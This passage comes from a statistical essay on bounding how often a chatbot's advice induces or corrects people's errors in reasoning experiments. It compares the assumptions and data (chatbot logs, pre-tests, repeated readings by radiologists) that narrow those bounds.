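| Both items pooled | 0 to 40% | 10% to 50% |
| First item | 0 to 20% | 40% to 60% |
| Second item | 20% to 40% | 0 to 20% |
| Average of the two items | 10% to 30% | 20% to 40% |

Analysing the items separately halves the width of both ranges without any new assumption. It requires no new data if the researchers have kept the answers to each item, so they should publish accuracy by item and arm.

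Small samples can make this method show harm that isn't there. In the first experiment by Shaw and Nave, the difference in accuracy between the arms on a single problem has a standard error of about 6 points. Even if advice had no effect, accuracy would fall by chance on about half the problems. Counting those falls as harm and the rises as zero would give an average induced error rate of about 2.5% from noise alone. So a researcher should check whether the falls are larger than chance would produce before adding them up.

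### When correct advice misleads and wrong advice helps

The no-reversal assumption would remove the ranges, but it can fail in ordinary ways. A correct answer may come with a poor explanation that makes a person doubt what they already knew. Someone may also misread a correct answer, and write $1.05 as the price of the ball when the chatbot gave $0.05. Wrong advice can also lead a person to the right answer. Someone who sees the wrong answer of ten cents might check it, though they might not have checked their own first guess, find that the bat and ball would then cost $1.20, and work out the right price.

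*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) distinguishes two versions of a similar assumption. The paper studies systems that require a person to choose from a short list of possible answers. If the list omits the correct answer, everyone who would have been right alone must be wrong. The assumption concerns items where the list includes the correct answer. The strong version is that the list never makes anyone wrong who would have been right alone. Nobody can verify this, because it compares a person's answers with and without the list, and only one of those answers exists. The weak version is that the list doesn't lower average accuracy on those items, which an experiment can check.

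The strong and weak assumptions can lead to very different estimates of harm. In an invented example, the correct answer is missing from 10% of lists, and people alone would get half of those items right, so those lists induce errors in 5% of all answers. On the other 90% of items, people alone are wrong 20% of the time, which is 18% of all answers. Under the strong assumption, the total harm is 5%. Under the weak one, induced errors on those other items can't outnumber corrected errors, which can't exceed 18% of all answers. The total harm could therefore be anything from 5% to 23%. Straitouri and colleagues can calculate these limits from the answers of people working alone, before anyone uses the system. In data from two earlier experiments, they found a trade-off between average accuracy and this kind of harm.

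With ordinary advice, researchers can test the weak version by looking for items where correct advice lowered accuracy or wrong advice raised it. They can do the same for groups of people, such as experts and novices. One clear reversal disproves the no-reversal assumption, but running many tests can produce false alarms. For example, seven problems and two kinds of advice give 14 comparisons. If advice had no effect and each comparison had a 5% chance of wrongly signalling a reversal, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 50%. Even if no test finds a reversal, the assumption could still be false.

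Records of what people did after opening the chatbot are more informative. Across the experiments by Shaw and Nave, people who opened the chatbot when it was wrong answered correctly 19.7% of the time, so the wrong advice can have corrected an error in at most that share of cases. The figure was 37.1% with payment and feedback, and 6.2% under time pressure. The no-reversal assumption is therefore safest when people are in a hurry, and weakest when they have both a reason to check the advice and the time to do so.

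### One lost answer each, or a few people losing nearly everything

A loss of 14.3 points is one problem in seven, so if the chatbot had been wrong on all seven problems, the average person would have lost one of the 3.2 right answers (45.8%) they would have got alone. Nearly everyone might have lost one answer, or about 31% of people, with typical ability, might have lost every right answer and the rest none, since 14.3 is 31% of 45.8. An employer might warn everybody in the first case, but try to find the people who always copy in the second.

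The spread of individual scores can help distinguish these patterns. Under the second pattern, at least 31% of people in the AI arm would get every problem wrong among those the chatbot got wrong. If far fewer people scored zero on those problems, we could reject that pattern. Researchers would need to publish how many people got each score, as well as the average.

Comparing groups of people can also show which groups a loss affects. These figures are from the third experiment, for the group without payment or feedback.

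| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the chatbot at most once | 47.6% | 41.9% |
| Opened it at least twice | 77.2% | 26.8% |

The averages for the whole group imply that roughly seven in ten people were in the second row. On the problem without a chatbot, all participants averaged 42.4%. The people who rarely opened the chatbot averaged 44.7% on the other problems, so the frequent users would probably have scored about 42% without it, and their net loss was about 15 points. The rare users lost little or nothing. The loss is concentrated among frequent users partly by definition, since people who don't open a chatbot can't copy its mistakes. Among the frequent users, the 15-point average could still reflect the same small loss for everyone or a large loss for a few.

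Personality and ability scores are harder to interpret. In the first experiment, people who did better on a short test of fluid intelligence were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, but they would probably have been more accurate without it too. Across all the experiments, people with higher scores had a smaller gap between their accuracy with right and wrong advice, while people who trusted AI had a larger one. That gap is the sum of *G* and *L*, so a small gap could mean that someone gains little from correct advice as well as losing little to wrong advice. The unaided arm in the first experiment took the same tests, so splitting its accuracy by test score would separate the two effects.

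### Narrowing the range with personal characteristics

To calculate Kallus's bounds, researchers divide people into types by such characteristics, find the lowest and highest possible share of induced errors for each type, and average the results. Suppose researchers had used a test before the reasoning experiment to divide people into two equal groups, with these invented scores when the chatbot was wrong.

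| | Right alone | Right with the AI | Induced errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger half | 70% | 55% | 15% to 45% |
| Weaker half | 21.6% | 8% | 13.6% to 21.6% |
| Everyone | 45.8% | 31.5% | 14.3% to 33.3% |

The upper limit falls from 45.8% to 33.3% because the weaker half had few right answers to lose. The lower limit stays at 14.3% because both halves became less accurate. The lower limit would rise if accuracy went up for one type of person and down for the other, as accuracy did for the two items above. Analysts can split the data by both type of person and item, and the range narrows further the better the types predict who will be right.

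In a randomized experiment, these bounds hold without any assumption about how people respond to advice. Without randomization, researchers must assume that the characteristics they measured account for every relevant difference between the people who got the advice and those who didn't. Either way, they must measure the characteristics before anyone sees the advice. Shaw and Nave measured trust in AI only after the reasoning problems, when some participants had already noticed the chatbot make a mistake. The advice may have affected those trust scores, so they aren't a safe way to define the types.

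### Assuming that the two answers are related

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, narrow the range with an assumption instead of more data. They consider the correlation between a person's two possible results. If it is positive, people who would be right alone are also more likely than others to be right with the AI. If it is zero, knowing that someone would be right alone says nothing about how they would do with the AI. Assuming that the correlation is zero or above gives a new upper limit:

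Induced errors ≤ share right without the AI × share wrong with the AI

Under this assumption, the chatbot could have induced errors in at most 31.4% of answers when it was wrong (0.458 × 0.685), down from 45.8%, and in at most 13.3% when it was right, down from 29.0%. When it was wrong, the maximum share of errors it could have induced falls from 67% to 46%. A court that accepts this assumption could conclude that the chatbot probably did not cause a randomly chosen error.

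The assumption is plausible for most advice. Knowledge helps people both with and without an AI, and anyone who ignores the advice gives the same answer either way, which raises the correlation. The assumption would fail if wrong advice mainly misled people who knew the answer and led those who didn't know it to find it.

Wu and colleagues demonstrate the method on 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom had a catheter inserted into the heart. The procedure lowered 30-day survival by an estimated 5.5 percentage points. Using 72 patient characteristics, the researchers calculated that it harmed between 7.4% and 29.0% of patients. The lower limit exceeds 5.5% because some types of patient appear to have benefited. Assuming a correlation of at least zero reduced the upper limit to 20.7%. Doctors chose who received the catheter, so these figures also depend on the 72 characteristics accounting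 for those choices.

Assuming that the correlation is not too high raises the lower limit on induced errors. With correct advice in the reasoning experiment, the highest correlation compatible with the averages is about 0.59, and the advice induced no errors only if the correlation was that high. If the correlation were 0.4, about 4% of answers would be errors induced by correct advice, even though average accuracy rose by 25 points.

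### Data that would show more, and what they cost

Chatbot logs are the easiest data to add, because many experiments already keep them. On problems where the chatbot was right, people opened it 54.4% of the time, and when they did, they rejected its answer 7.3% of the time. If the chatbot has no effect on people who don't open it, its correct advice could have induced errors in at most 4.0% of answers to these problems, the ones where people opened it and rejected its answer.

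When the chatbot was wrong, people opened it on 52.8% of problems and rejected its answer in 20.2% of those cases, so at most 10.7% of all answers were right after someone had opened it. In total, 31.5% of answers were right, so people got at least 20.8% right without opening it. Those answers would also have been right without access to the chatbot. People without AI got 45.8% right, so the chatbot can have induced errors in at most 25.0% of answers. The table shows induced errors as a share of all answers under each assumption.

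| Assumption in addition to random assignment | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 29.0% | 14.3% to 45.8% |
| Correlation of zero or above | 0 to 13.3% | 14.3% to 31.4% |
| An unopened chatbot has no effect | 0 to 4.0% | 14.3% to 25.0% |
| No reversals | 0 | 14.3% |

The third row is probably the most useful, because it allows some reversals and its assumption passed the rough check in the analysis section. It also limits how many errors can be attributed to the chatbot. People opened the chatbot and copied its wrong answer in about 42% of cases, and at least 17 of those 42 percentage points would have been errors without it. Logs are less useful when the advice is always on screen, because researchers can't tell who ignored it.

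A short test before assignment provides Kallus's types and takes each participant a few minutes. Observing the same person answer the same item with and without the AI provides much more information but takes much more work. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) analyses existing data on 227 radiologists who assessed chest X-rays. In separate sessions, 33 of them read 60 cases under four conditions, with and without AI and with and without the patient's history, for a total of 240 readings each. Another 35 read 50 cases without AI and then reviewed the same cases with it, which is quicker but mixes the effect of the AI with that of a second look.

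Average accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Radiologists who were less accurate alone tended to gain more, as did those whose confidence was closer to their actual accuracy. Martin measured each radiologist's ability on cases other than the one being compared, because otherwise a single unlucky reading would make someone look both less able and more improved by the AI. The effects were small, with a typical difference in either trait corresponding to a difference in gain of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 points. These are patterns across radiologists, so they can't show whether the AI helped a particular radiologist on a particular scan.

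Comparing a radiologist's readings of the same scan with and without AI doesn't show whether the AI changed the answer, because people sometimes change their minds without any advice. If radiologists also read some scans twice without AI, researchers can estimate how many additional answers changed because of the AI, but not which ones.

In an ask-first arm, people answer once before seeing the AI's advice and again within minutes, after seeing it. Committing to a first answer may change how they treat the advice. Adding this arm to an experiment with a control group would partly check for this, because if committing has no effect, the arm's final accuracy should match that of people who saw the advice straight away. In the earlier sample-size example, with two AI-wrong items per person, the extra arm would need another 842 people to detect a difference of 5 points. A match would make the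 ask-first counts of corrected and induced errors more credible, although two equal averages could again come from different people being right.
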